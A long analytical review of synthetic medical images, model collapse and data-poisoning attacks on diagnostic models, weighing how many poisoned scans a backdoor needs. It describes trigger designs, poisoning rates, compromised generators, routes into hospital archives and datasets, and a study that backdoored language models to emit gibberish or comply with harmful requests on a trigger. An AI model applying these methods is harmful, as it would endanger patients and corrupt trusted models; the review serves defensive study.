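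Doctors' judgement of synthetic images is no more dependable. In *Clinically-guided Data Synthesis for Laryngeal Lesion Detection* (2025), specialists trying to tell synthetic images of the larynx from real ones had an AUROC of 0.507, no better than guessing. The images improved a lesion detector most when they added 10% to the training set, and larger amounts helped less.

Prakash and colleagues had radiologists score about 200 sets of synthetic X-rays, then adjusted the generator to match their preferences. In a test with 10% of the real pneumonia data, real images alone gave an F1 score of 0.110. Adding the original synthetic images raised it to 0.146, while adding images in the preferred style raised it to 0.118. Each setting was run only twice, so these differences may be due to chance, but they don't suggest that images radiologists prefer make better training data.

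### Generators trained on their own output

The experiments of He and colleagues have caused more alarm, partly because they report that false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" for patients with serious disease, rose from 13% to 40%. The model was given real X-rays throughout, but in each round it was trained on reports written by its predecessor. The result shows that false descriptions of real images can harm a model, but it is not evidence about fake pathology.

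The image experiments used a small diffusion model, trained on 5,534 chest X-rays shrunk to 128 × 128 pixels. They compared classifiers trained on 5,000 real X-rays with classifiers trained on 5,000 synthetic ones, and tested both on 500 real X-rays. Training on synthetic images instead of real ones lowered the AUROC by 0.13 for lung lesions and by 0.08 for both pleural effusion and fractures. Adding 4,000 synthetic X-rays to 1,000 real ones improved performance slightly for some conditions and worsened it for others.

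Some of these differences are imprecise. Khosravi and colleagues found that about 2% of MIMIC-CXR images show a fracture, and at that rate 500 test images would include about ten. An AUROC near 0.7 based on ten fractures has a standard error of roughly 0.09, so the measured drop of 0.08 could be due to chance. Effusion is much more common, so its drop is more credible.

The labels may have been part of the problem. The generator did not take a diagnosis as input, so its images were presumably labeled by the existing classifier that He and colleagues used to estimate which diseases the fakes showed. Such a classifier makes mistakes on real X-rays and probably more on blurry fakes. Khosravi and colleagues gave their generator the diagnoses and trained it on 13 times as many images. They needed only twice as many synthetic X-rays as real ones to match a classifier trained on real data.

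He and colleagues also trained generators in sequence, each on 5,534 images from the one before. The FID rose from 22.9 in the first generation to 51.3, 78.8 and 115.9 in the next three. Consolidation and pneumonia became rarer in the generated images, and the share of male patients rose from 53% to about 70%. This loss of variety and accuracy over successive generations is called model collapse.

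Even a perfect generator would lose rare findings in this kind of closed loop. If one X-ray in 5,534 shows a particular finding, the chance that a random sample of 5,534 images contains no example of it is (1 − 1/5,534)^5,534, or about 37%. Once the finding is missing from a training set, later generators have nothing to learn it from. Real generators also add their own errors in each round.

New real data limits the drift. Suppose each generator adds an error e and passes on the errors in its training data, a fraction α of which is fresh real images. The total error d then changes from one generation to the next as

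new d = (1 − α) × old d + e.

With no real data, d grows by e each round, and the FID in He and colleagues' experiment did rise in roughly equal steps. With 25% real data (α = 0.25), d levels off at e/α, or 4e, and with 75% it levels off at about 1.3e. This model assumes that errors simply add up, but it explains why a small share of real data slows collapse and a large share nearly stops it. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found in simulations that generated data stayed stable when 90% of each round's training data was real.

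Researchers disagree about how much real data is enough to prevent model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it, while *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) cites studies in which mixing in real data reduced or prevented it.

He and colleagues tested mixtures with 25%, 50% and 75% real X-rays. They measured how many years, on average, the ages of the synthetic patients would have to shift to match those of the real ones. After four generations, this gap was 10.3 years with no real data, 10.5 with 25%, 8.6 with 50% and 7.6 with 75%. Adding 25% real data therefore didn't narrow the gap, and even 75% narrowed it by only about a quarter. Generating up to five times as many images hardly helped either, lowering the final FID from 192 to 172.

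Filtering looked more promising. He and colleagues discarded the worst quarter of the synthetic images before mixing in 25% real ones, which improved the final FID by 40%, close to the FID for 50% real data without filtering. But the filter scored images partly on the same network features that the FID uses, so some improvement was guaranteed. They evaluated both mixing and filtering by the FID and the patient mix, and did not report whether a diagnostic model trained on the resulting X-rays made fewer errors.

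Model collapse is a risk when generators train on the output of earlier generators over many rounds. A hospital that trains one diagnostic model on a single batch of synthetic scans doesn't repeat this cycle, but its model could still be harmed if the generator had trained on an archive already full of fakes.

### What separates useful fakes from harmful ones

A synthetic image's label is correct only if the generator drew what the developer asked for, and generators sometimes fail to. Tushar and colleagues tested an earlier generator, MAISI-v2, by asking it to reproduce 43 real nodules smaller than 10 mm. Detection software found all 43 in the real scans but only 2 in the MAISI-v2 versions, compared with 30 in the versions from the newer generator. In some of the failures, the nodule was faint or missing. These failures had little effect on the cancer classification test. With 10% of the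 real data, the AUROC was 0.77 with MAISI-v2 images and 0.80 with images from the newer generator, both far above the 0.59 without synthetic images.

Truthful labels are not enough if every fake shows the disease too clearly. Diffusion models have a setting called the guidance scale, s, that exaggerates whatever the user asked for. At each step, the software estimates the noise with and without the requested diagnosis, and then uses

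estimate with diagnosis + s × (estimate with diagnosis − estimate without).

Khosravi and colleagues made three synthetic copies of their training set with the same patients' labels but different values of s, and trained a classifier on each.

| Training images | FID | AUROC on real X-rays | AUROC on synthetic X-rays made the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | – | 0.805 | – |
| Synthetic, s = 0 | 6.4 | 0.797 | 0.802 |
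| Synthetic, s = 4 | 7.4 | 0.741 | 0.967 |
| Synthetic, s = 7.5 | 13.9 | 0.698 | 0.984 |

The labels on the exaggerated images were, if anything, easier to confirm. A classifier trained on real X-rays had an AUROC of 0.925 on the images made with s = 7.5, compared with 0.805 on real ones. But classifiers trained on those images learned to rely on obvious signs of disease and did poorly on real patients, whose signs are often subtle. A developer who tested only on synthetic images would have picked the worst of the three training sets. Strict filtering may reduce variety in a similar way. When Prakash and colleagues kept only the 10% of their synthetic images that best matched the name of the disease, the F1 score fell from 0.289 to 0.258.

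Fakes must also fit the anatomy, at least in the respects the model relies on. In *Diffusion-Based Tumor Inpainting for Renal Segmentation under Clinical Data Scarcity*, Sedykh, Ussanov and colleagues (2026) inserted kidney tumours into healthy CT scans to supplement at most about 19 real tumour cases. A CT scan is a stack of slices, and a generator that drew the tumour separately in each slice gave no consistent benefit. Generators that kept the tumour consistent from slice to slice cut false positives from about 18–20% to 3–6% without lowering Dice. A generator that took account of only the two previous slices worked as well as one that produced the whole volume at once. The anatomy doesn't have to be perfect, though, since Walsh and colleagues' method sometimes put lesions in unlikely parts of the spinal cord and still helped.

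The number of real scans left in the training set probably matters most. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) tested both adding synthetic images and replacing real ones with them, using microscope images of embryos. Adding synthetic images improved the classifiers even when the real dataset was large. Replacing real images lowered accuracy to varying degrees, and every model did significantly worse once more than 60% of them were gone. Developers therefore risk little beyond wasted computing time if they keep every real scan, have real examples of each diagnosis and label the synthetic images accurately. Discarding real scans to make room for synthetic ones can lower accuracy even if every label is right.

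## Can a few hundred poisoned images be enough?

Lowering a model's general performance usually takes a large share of bad images, because the model still learns the correct rule from the clean ones. Planting a backdoor can take far fewer. In one experiment on skin photographs, fewer than 300 false labels made a model classify benign lesions as malignant when they had pen marks beside them. Some researchers argue that a few hundred images are enough however large the training set is. Their best evidence comes from language models, and their reasoning doesn't hold for fake lesions that look like real disease.

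### Why a trigger needs so few images

When fake nodules look like real ones, the correct labels on the real nodules counteract the false labels on the fakes. A model therefore starts to miss nodules only when the falsely labelled share of these look-alike images, the local contamination share, is high enough. A backdoor attacker avoids this problem by using a mark that no clean image contains, so the share is 100% whether the attacker adds ten images or a thousand.

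If an attacker adds healthy brain scans with such a mark to the training data and labels them "tumour", the model still learns from the clean scans to label healthy brains as healthy. It can fit both sets of labels by learning one exception, which is to answer "tumour" whenever the mark is present. The exception doesn't reduce accuracy on clean scans because none of them has the mark.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) experimented on images of handwritten digits, placing a mark in a corner that they had confirmed was always dark in the originals. When they trained networks to misread a marked digit as a different digit, the networks gave the attacker's answer at least 99.9% of the time, while the error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. Some of the networks had developed filters that responded specifically to the mark.

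One poisoned image may not be enough, even at a local share of 100%. A large network can memorise it without learning what the mark means, and a rule that outweighs everything else in the picture takes many small adjustments to build. But the number of adjustments depends on the number of poisoned images, not on their share of the training set. If the model initially gives marked healthy scans a tumour probability of 0.01, each one adds a penalty of −ln(0.01), or about 4.6. Together, 250 of them add about 1,150 on the first pass, whether the training set has 10,000 images or a million. This basic argument for a constant count assumes that training on clean images doesn't gradually erase what the model has learned about the mark.

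### Backdoors in medical images

In *FIBA*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration on medical images. Using 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight diagnostic classes, they trained a classifier to label any lesion as actinic keratosis, a precancerous growth, if a faint trigger was spread across the photograph. The attack almost always worked, and accuracy on clean photographs fell by less than one percentage point. Three older kinds of trigger did about as well. They poisoned 10% of the training data, or nearly 1,700 photographs in each training set. They also designed a backdoor that makes a model outline kidney tumours as healthy kidney, and poisoned 30% of the training data for that task.

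In *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*, Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026) tried two triggers on brain MRI: a tiny change in the brightness of the black background and a slight warping of the image. On skin photographs, they used the pen marks that doctors sometimes leave beside a lesion.

Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026), in *Secure yet fragile*, studied federated training, in which hospitals train a shared model by exchanging model updates instead of patients' scans. They simulated five hospitals training a vision-language model, which classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions. They don't state what share of the images they poisoned.

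| Study and trigger or training method | Images | Poisoned share | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, faint overall change | Skin lesions | 10% | 85.4% (86.2% without poisoning) | 99.5% |
| Nikulins and colleagues, background brightness | Brain MRI | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Nikulins and colleagues, warping | Brain MRI | 10% | 97% | 96% |
| Nikulins and colleagues, pen marks | Skin lesions | 5% | 95% | 96% |
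| Fime and colleagues, FedAvg | Colon tissue | Not stated | 18.7% (84.7%) | 99.9% |
| Fime and colleagues, FedProx | Colon tissue | Not stated | 76% (75.5%) | 51–56% |
| Fime and colleagues, FedAvg | Kidney cells | Not stated | 32.1% (59.0%) | 100% |
| Fime and colleagues, FedProx | Kidney cells | Not stated | 43–45% (46.0%) | 99.8–100% |

The pen-mark experiment is the best medical evidence that a few hundred images can be enough. Nikulins and colleagues found 335 photographs with pen marks, 294 of benign lesions and 41 of malignant ones, and labelled them all malignant. The 10% poisoning rate they report is a share of the malignant class only. They used 70% of the full set of 6,700 photographs for training, so the model probably learned the backdoor from about 200 false labels among 4,700 images.

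However, Nikulins and colleagues moved every pen-marked photograph into the malignant class, which left no marked images labeled benign to counteract the backdoor. In the original collection, 88% of the marked lesions were benign. An attacker who could only add images would have to outnumber those correct labels, and would need more images for a larger collection.

Nikulins and colleagues conclude that poisoning "as little as 10%" of the data is enough. They chose that rate because earlier studies, including *BadNets*, had used it, and they didn't try a lower one, so the minimum could be much smaller. In practice, rescaling pixel values, a common step in preparing scans, can erase the brightness trigger.

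The federated results need more caution. With FedAvg, the standard way of combining hospitals' updates, the attack success rate was between 71% and 100% on three sets of images. But accuracy on clean colon tissue fell from 84.7% to 18.7%, so a routine test would immediately expose the model. Accuracy on kidney cells was exactly 32.07% at all three attack strengths, and FedPer, a training method that keeps part of the model separate at each hospital, gave the same figure. These models probably gave the same answer for every image, in which case their attack success rate would be 100% even if they ignored the trigger.

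FedProx, which limits how far each hospital's model can drift from the shared one, produced a more credible backdoor. On kidney cells, accuracy hardly changed and nearly every attack succeeded, although the model was wrong more than half the time even without poisoning. On colon tissue, about half the attacks succeeded. With FedPer, the success rate on colon tissue was 9–11%, about what guessing among nine classes would give. Fime and colleagues don't report how often each model chose the attacker's class when the trigger was absent, which would show how much of the success was due to the trigger.

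### The claim that 100 to 500 images are always enough

Abtahi argues that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise medical AI regardless of the size of the training set, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. In the paper's hypothetical example of 250 poisoned images among a million, the model misses early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. The paper draws on 41 earlier studies and reports no attack of its own. It rates confidence in its radiology scenario as "medium", defined as support from similar studies in related fields.

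For convolutional networks, a type widely used to read scans, Abtahi's summary table lists success rates of 70–95% with 100–500 poisoned images in training sets of 10,000 to 1 million. Abtahi also writes that an attack takes about 200 to 400 poisoned images whether the network is trained on 10,000 images or a million. Abtahi cites the 2019 journal version of *BadNets* for these figures. The 2017 version doesn't contain this comparison. Gu and colleagues tested handwritten digits and a collection of 8,612 traffic sign images, neither of which is medical. They varied the share of poisoned digits but not the size of the training set.

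They also used far more than 500 poisoned images. They report that the digit attack succeeded with only 10% of the training images poisoned. The standard digit collection has 60,000 training images, so 10% is at least 6,000. Their attacker also ran the whole training process and could adjust its settings when the network failed to learn the backdoor. Someone who can only slip scans into a hospital's archive has much less control.

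Abtahi's figures for vision transformers, a newer type of image network, have a similar problem. The table lists 200–400 poisoned images and cites a 2018 paper, but the vision transformer dates from 2020. The table also points to ten more references in a supplement without linking them to particular rows, so some of the figures may have other support.

The paper also cites Schwarzschild and colleagues in arguing that the number of poisoned images matters and the percentage doesn't. Their experiment kept the percentage at 1% while the training set grew from 500 images to 50,000, so the number of poisoned images rose from 5 to 500. If the number alone determined success, every attack should have become more effective. One backdoor attack's success rate rose from 6% to 92%, but the success rate of an attack without a trigger fell from 100% to 26%. The experiment supports the criticism of percentages,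 but it doesn't show that an attack needs the same number of poisoned images whatever the size of the training set.

### Where the constant count has support

The strongest evidence comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

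Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model. They taught a model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and the amount of clean data made little difference to how often the attack worked.

These document counts don't translate directly into scan counts. A language model learns to predict every word or word fragment in a document, and each poisoned document had 400 to 900 fragments of gibberish after the trigger. On average, 250 documents therefore gave the model about 160,000 fragments of gibberish to learn from. A classifier gets one label per scan, so 250 poisoned scans give it 250 labels to learn from per pass through the data. A segmentation model may be closer to a language model because it gets a label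 for every pixel.

In the main experiment, the larger models were trained on more data, and larger models tend to need fewer examples to learn something. To account for this, Souly and colleagues also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, and the backdoor still worked. That test covered only a fourfold range of data, whereas a hospital network that expanded its archive from 10,000 scans to a million without changing its model would increase its data a hundredfold.

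*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) provides evidence closer to medical imaging. Its models were trained on photographs and captions from the internet and are the same general type that Fime and colleagues later adapted to medical images. Carlini and Terzis measured the backdoor's strength by how similar the model judged two unrelated photographs to be when both contained the trigger. With 300 poisoned photographs, the backdoor was about equally strong in training sets of 50,000 to 3 million. With 75, its strength held steady in sets of up to a million photographs but fell at two and three million. In a separate test with 300 poisoned photographs among 3 million, about half the attacks produced the intended wrong classification.

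These results don't settle whether the number of poisoned photographs matters or their share of the training data. The 300 photographs made up 0.01% of even the largest training set. The 75 photographs still worked at 0.0075% but were less effective at 0.00375%. A minimum share between those two figures would explain the results as well as a minimum number would. To tell the two explanations apart, Carlini and Terzis would have needed to put the 300 photographs in a set of perhaps 8 million.

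Forgetting could explain why size seems irrelevant at first and then starts to matter. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor gradually weakened when they continued training on clean text. Suppose that each poisoned image adds one unit of strength to a backdoor, and that each image the model trains on erases a fraction f of the strength built up so far. With m poisoned images in a training set of N, the strength stops growing when gains and losses balance:

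m/N = f × strength, so strength = (m/N)/f.

Over a long enough training run, the backdoor's strength therefore depends on the contamination rate, m/N. In a short run, little has been erased, so only the number of poisoned images matters. If f is one in a million and the model makes five passes through the data, 250 poisoned images build a strength of about 1,220 in a set of 10,000, 980 in a set of 100,000 and 250 in a set of a million. The first tenfold increase in size reduces the strength by a fifth, and the second reduces what remains by three quarters. This value of f is invented, and nobody knows the real value for a diagnostic model.

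Model size matters too. In Carlini and Terzis's experiments, models with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, those with 5 million learned it in some runs, and those with 30 million learned it every time. The same number of poisoned scans might therefore compromise a large network but not a small one.

### Attacks without a trigger

An attacker who wants a model to misread one particular image may need almost no poisoned data. Carlini and Terzis added copies of a chosen photograph with false captions to the training set. Three copies among 3 million photographs made the model choose the attacker's label, out of 1,000 possible, 40% of the time. In a different collection of 15 million, 15 copies worked 20% of the time. If only the number of copies mattered, 15 should have worked more often than three, but with only 32 models in each test, the difference could be due to chance.

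This method requires the attacker to have the target image before training. A hospital's model normally reads scans taken after it was trained, so the attacker would have to rely on the model making the same error on similar scans. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this for attacks that slightly alter training images without changing their labels. One such attack succeeded 92% of the time on the exact target photograph but only 7% of the time on its mirror image. A new scan of the same patient would usually differ from the old one much more than a mirror image does.

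The success of these attacks also depends heavily on the test conditions. When Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated the original experiments for four published methods, including two backdoors with hidden triggers, success rates were 69% to 92%. They then tested six methods under the same conditions, poisoning 500 of 50,000 training photographs and starting the networks from random parameters. The best method succeeded 26% of the time, and the other five less than 3%.

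The two backdoors in that group did much worse than the one in *BadNets*, probably because the poisoned photographs kept their correct labels. A network can learn to label a frog "frog" without using the trigger. But if someone marks a healthy brain scan and labels it "tumour", only the mark explains the label. Attackers who keep the labels correct to avoid notice may therefore need more images or a more favourable setting.

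The best method in that test does much better when the attacker knows more. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* reports an average success rate of 78.9% for this method at the same 1% poisoning rate. In that study, the attacker knew the network's design and how the developer would train it, and training lasted 40 passes through the data. Schwarzschild and colleagues averaged over three network designs, only one of which the attacker had access to, and trained for 200 passes.

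The attack's success rate also varied widely between targets. The 78.9% average comes from 900 combinations of an aeroplane photograph and a false label, each tried eight times. The attack succeeded every time for 58.7% of the combinations, but less than 40% of the time for 17.4%.

Some of this variation can be predicted without running an attack. The researchers trained 100 clean networks and recorded how often each photograph was classified correctly during training. Attacks on photographs that the networks often got wrong succeeded 93.8% of the time on average. For photographs that the networks almost always got right, the success rate was as low as 47.3% for some false labels. If scans behave the same way, the faint nodules that a model only just detects, and that radiologists most need its help with, would be easier to hide than large, obvious tumours.

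### From triggers to fake lesions

For an attack without a trigger to succeed at a threshold of 0.5, the fake lesions that pass for real must outnumber the correctly labelled examples of real disease. Larger collections normally contain more of these real examples. The table shows how many real examples the fakes would have to outnumber if every fake passed for real.

| How common the finding is | 10,000 real scans | 100,000 real scans | 1,000,000 real scans |
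|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

By this estimate, 250 perfect fakes could hide a finding that appears in one of every 10,000 scans, even in a collection of a million, but not one that appears in one of every 1,000. If only a tenth of the fakes pass for real, all the numbers in the table would be ten times higher.

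One or ten fake scans would be too few, because a network could memorise them without changing how it reads others. The fakes have to outnumber the real examples, and there must be enough of them for the model to learn a rule. The number needed to learn a rule was between 100 and 250 documents for the gibberish backdoor in language models, but it is unknown for fake lesions.

In Abtahi's lung cancer example, clean and poisoned examples compete in the same way if the trigger is the patients' demographic group, since the clean data also include patients from that group. Suppose the group makes up 10% of a million scans and 1% of its members have early lung cancer. The training set then contains 1,000 correctly labelled cancers from the group. Adding 250 cancers labelled "healthy" gives a local contamination share of 20%, so the model would still score such cancers at about 0.8. With 10,000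 scans, the group would have only ten correctly labelled cancers, the share would be 96%, and the model would miss nearly all such cancers. A larger dataset therefore protects patients in this case, contrary to the paper's main claim.

An attacker could avoid the competition by giving the fake lesions a texture that no real lesion has, which would make the texture a trigger. A few hundred poisoned images might then be enough, but the attacker would also have to tamper with each patient's scan. Anyone able to do that could add or remove a tumour directly, as Mirsky and colleagues did without poisoning any training data. A physical trigger such as a pen mark is more practical because it doesn't require access to the hospital's files.

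An experiment that nobody appears to have run could test whether a fixed number of fake lesions does the same harm regardless of the size of the training set. Researchers would keep 250 mislabelled fake nodules fixed and add more real scans, once using only healthy scans and once using scans with the usual proportion of nodules. If only the number of fakes matters, the model should miss the same share of real nodules however many scans of either kind are added. If the number of real nodules matters too, adding healthy scans should offer little protection, while adding scans with nodules should restore the model's ability to find them.

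## How could fake images get into a training set, and has it happened?

Fake images could enter through a hospital's archive, a public dataset, a hospital contributing to a shared training project, or a generator that a developer trusts to make synthetic scans. AI-written reports can also put false labels on real scans. Audits of public collections have found many accidental faults, including copied images and wrong labels. Researchers have poisoned medical imaging models in experiments, but the attacks on hospitals that Abtahi describes are hypothetical.

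| Route | Access needed | What it could carry |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital archive | A job at the hospital or a break-in to its network | Up to every stored scan |
| Public dataset | An account on an open site, or approval from a curated archive | Thousands of images in one upload |
| Shared training project | Control of one hospital's data | That hospital's whole contribution, or 2% of the total with 50 equal partners |
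| Compromised generator | A model that developers choose to download | Any share of the synthetic images |
| AI-written reports | None, because the errors are accidental | False labels on any scan with an AI-drafted report |

### Hospital archives

Hospitals store scans on a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), a server that collects images from the scanners and sends them to radiologists. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues tested the security of one hospital's radiology network with the hospital's permission. They gained covert access and intercepted a scan of a medical dummy, so they could have altered scans before a radiologist read them. They also found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 PACS servers exposed to the internet.

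More recently, *Navigating the unseen peril* cited a US health department estimate of over 275 million unsecured images across 130 health systems. Someone who can view a stored image can't necessarily change it, so these figures don't measure how many archives an attacker could contaminate.

A hospital employee may be able to poison a training set without breaking in, because radiology technicians and research coordinators already have the access needed. In one of Abtahi's scenarios, an insider adds 250 to 300 poisoned images to the scans that a hospital collects for retraining its pneumonia model.

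An attacker with access to the archive won't necessarily create false labels, because labels often come from radiologists' reports. If someone adds a nodule before the radiologist reads the scan, the report will probably mention it, since the radiologists in the blind CT-GAN trial nearly always diagnosed the injected cancers. The patient may be seriously harmed, but the label will match the altered image, so the scan is unlikely to damage a model. To create a false label, the attacker would have to alter the scan after the radiologist has read it, or change the report.

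### Public datasets

Some public archives are much harder to contaminate than others. According to *Navigating the unseen peril*, experts check every collection submitted to The Cancer Imaging Archive, a large US repository, and submission to some archives takes months. Kaggle, a popular site for sharing datasets, has hosted medical collections with almost no information about their origin.

*From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* tested two automated checks that a repository might use, one for image quality and one for signs that an image was AI-generated. It ran them on 5,000 chest X-rays from SynthCheX, a public set of 75,649 images openly declared to be synthetic, and 152 (3%) passed both. At the same rate, about 2,300 images in the full set would pass.

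But a submitter would struggle to predict which fake images would pass. When an AI model picked the 20 most promising images from 1,000, one or two passed both checks, compared with two of 20 picked at random. Someone trying to plant hundreds of fakes this way would have to submit thousands that the repository rejects, which would probably attract attention.

Accidental contamination is easier. People often combine existing datasets and republish them under a new name. If someone did this with SynthCheX and left out its description, the next user might think the images came from real patients. *Navigating the unseen peril* also warns about phone cameras that use AI to alter photographs automatically. A patient who sends a dermatologist a picture of a mole may not know that the phone has changed it, and the picture could later become training data.

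### What audits have found

Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, examined 565,000 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets. They found at least 118,000 duplicate or near-duplicate pairs involving 65,000 scans (about 12%), so each of those scans matched three or four others on average. A fake planted in one dataset could therefore spread to several, and a developer who merged them would train on it several times. The fake would also be hard to trace. Of the 12 published collections they list, ten have limited records of where their images came from, and the other two record it only in filenames.

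Copies are also common in smaller collections. Vangala, Guda and colleagues audited three widely used sets of brain tumour MRI images in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026). In the most popular set, 460 of the 1,600 test images (28.8%) had a near-duplicate in the training set. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) reports 569 such images (35.6%) in what appears to be the same collection.

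If a falsely labelled fake has copies in both the training and test sets, a model that repeats the false label is scored as correct. Removing the duplicates might not reveal a problem. When Vangala and colleagues removed duplicates, the average score of their nine types of model changed by less than 0.01.

The audit also found wrong labels. The creator of the most popular collection had noted that another of the three contained wrongly categorised gliomas, and so had taken test images from elsewhere. *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026) found substantial disagreement between experts' readings of images and the enlarged-heart labels in MIMIC-CXR, the Boston chest X-ray collection. The main cause was what radiologists chose to report, rather than errors in extracting labels from their reports.

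Poor documentation makes such errors hard to trace. *VIDS* (2026), which proposes a documentation standard, gave four well-known imaging datasets an average of 0.4 out of 5 for recording who made each annotation, when and with what software. The score is low partly because the datasets predate the standard, but the missing information would matter to anyone investigating a suspicious label.

The clearest case of bad images reaching a published model involves photographs of faces. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* describes a Kaggle dataset that supposedly showed 1,024 different stroke patients. The images included people with Bell's palsy (a facial paralysis with a different cause), infants, celebrities and obvious duplicates. Researchers had used the dataset to train a model to detect strokes. Kaggle removed it only after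 a journal complained about copyright, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*.

These were real photographs with false labels, not generated images. The audits of scans checked for copies, shared patients, wrong labels and missing records, so we can't use them to estimate how many generated images public collections contain.

### One hospital in a shared project

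Hospitals in federated training don't share their scans, so someone who controls one hospital's data can contaminate it without the other hospitals seeing the images. In Abtahi's example, 50 hospitals have 20,000 images each, and 250 of the images at one hospital are poisoned. Those 250 images make up only 0.025% of the combined data but about 1.2% of that hospital's own, so that hospital has the best chance of finding them.

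If 50 hospitals contribute equally, one that submits only fakes could supply just 2% of the images. Rare diseases are less protected, because a single specialist centre may supply most of the examples. If a centre supplied 80 of a project's 100 scans of a rare tumour and labelled them all "healthy", 80% of the scans of that tumour would be contaminated.

An attacker at a participating hospital could also tamper with the model updates directly, without using any fake images.

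### Compromised generators

A developer who downloads someone else's image generator also has to trust the person who trained it. In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) counted more than 1,100 versions of ControlNet, an add-on for steering image generators, on the public site Hugging Face. Anyone can upload one there with little or no verification.

*Data-Chain Backdoor* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that a tampered image generator can pass a backdoor to a classifier. The generators drew the requested objects correctly but added a hidden trigger to images of one class. Classifiers trained on these images then assigned that class to other pictures containing the trigger, with success rates of about 60% to nearly 100% on a standard set of small photographs. Tampering with an existing large generator was harder. Ordinary retraining of Stable Diffusion produced a success rate of only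 2.5%, so Lu and colleagues had to develop a special training method to raise it.

The tampered generator needn't mark many images. Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPO-Diffusion*, built one that put a coloured square in about 6–8% of the images it made for one of 43 types of traffic sign. In a training set with 1,000 images per type, that would be about 60 to 80 marked images out of 43,000. The resulting classifier gave the attacker's answer for 98.5% of signs with the square, and its accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 2%.

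Neither team tested medical images, and both attacks need a trigger, so an attacker would have to get that trigger into a patient's scan. An image generator that draws a disease wrongly could do harm without a trigger. Such errors can happen by accident. MAISI-v2, for example, failed to reproduce most small lung nodules.

### AI-written reports

He and colleagues cite figures showing that 31.5% of US hospitals had already deployed generative AI in their clinical work and another 24.7% planned to do so soon. The tools they describe mainly write text, such as draft reports and discharge summaries, so the immediate risk to imaging models is false labels on real scans. If a tool writes "no acute findings" for a patient with a partially collapsed lung and the doctor doesn't correct it, a developer may later use that X-ray as an example of healthy lungs.

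He and colleagues simulated repeated training on AI-written reports but didn't measure how many errors hospital records contain. Suppose a hospital takes 100,000 X-rays a year, AI drafts a third of the reports, and one draft in 100 omits a finding that the doctor also misses. About 330 X-rays a year would have a report with a missing finding. These rates are invented. Real omissions would probably cluster among faint findings, where a few hundred false labels could outnumber the correct ones.

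### Why poison a model instead of altering one scan?

Altering one patient's scan has a more obvious payoff than poisoning a training set. Mirsky and colleagues list insurance fraud, extortion, murder and forcing a politician out of office among possible motives. Healthcare in Europe quotes a warning that someone could use a fabricated fracture in a fraudulent lawsuit. In each case, the attacker chooses the victim, and the false diagnosis takes effect when a doctor or insurer relies on the scan.

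Poisoning a model is slower and less certain. The developer has to train on the fakes, the model has to pass its tests, and a hospital has to start using it. Even then, the attacker can't choose individual victims without a trigger, and a radiologist may correct the model's errors.

Poisoning makes more sense for someone who wants to harm many patients or discredit a competitor's product. In Abtahi's largest scenario, a hostile state, a competitor or an insider plants 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned samples at a company that supplies its model to 50 to 200 institutions. Abtahi gives a price only for a different scheme, which corrupts written records rather than scans. In it, 200 to 500 people pose as patients over 12 to 18 months so that AI note-taking software records their false histories. Abtahi estimates that paying them would cost $20,000 to $200,000, though a table in the paper starts the range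 at $50,000, and the estimate includes no other costs. Abtahi rates confidence in this scenario as low.

Contamination could also be a side effect of extortion. An attacker might alter some of a hospital's stored scans and demand money to reveal which ones. If the hospital refused to pay, the altered scans would stay in its archive with reports that no longer matched them.

Researchers who invent data to get published could do similar damage without meaning to. Retraction Watch reports that Adrian Barnett, the statistician who flagged the stroke photographs, had earlier found signs of fabrication in two other Kaggle datasets. These are apparently the two that Barnett's university, QUT (2026), says were used in 125 peer-reviewed studies, and they seem to contain patient records rather than images.

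### Has anyone done it outside an experiment?

Abtahi describes eight attacks on medical AI and calls them "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents". The paper includes no search of hospital incident reports, so it is weak evidence that no real attack has happened. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry titled *AI-Generated Deepfake X-Rays Deceive Radiologists and AI Systems* (2026), but it covers an experiment in which radiologists tried to recognise fakes, not an attack. In a press release on the same experiment, RSNA warns that hackers could inject synthetic images into a hospital's network, but doesn't report that anyone has.

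Poisoning may be rare, or hospitals may fail to notice it. Abtahi estimates that detection would take 6 to 12 months in one part of the paper, 6 to 24 months in another, and more than two years in some cases. These are expert judgements, which can't be checked against a measured delay because no attack is known. A two-year delay could explain why nobody has reported an attack from 2025, but not why nobody has reported one from 2020. If there were many early attacks, most must have gone undetected or been kept secret.

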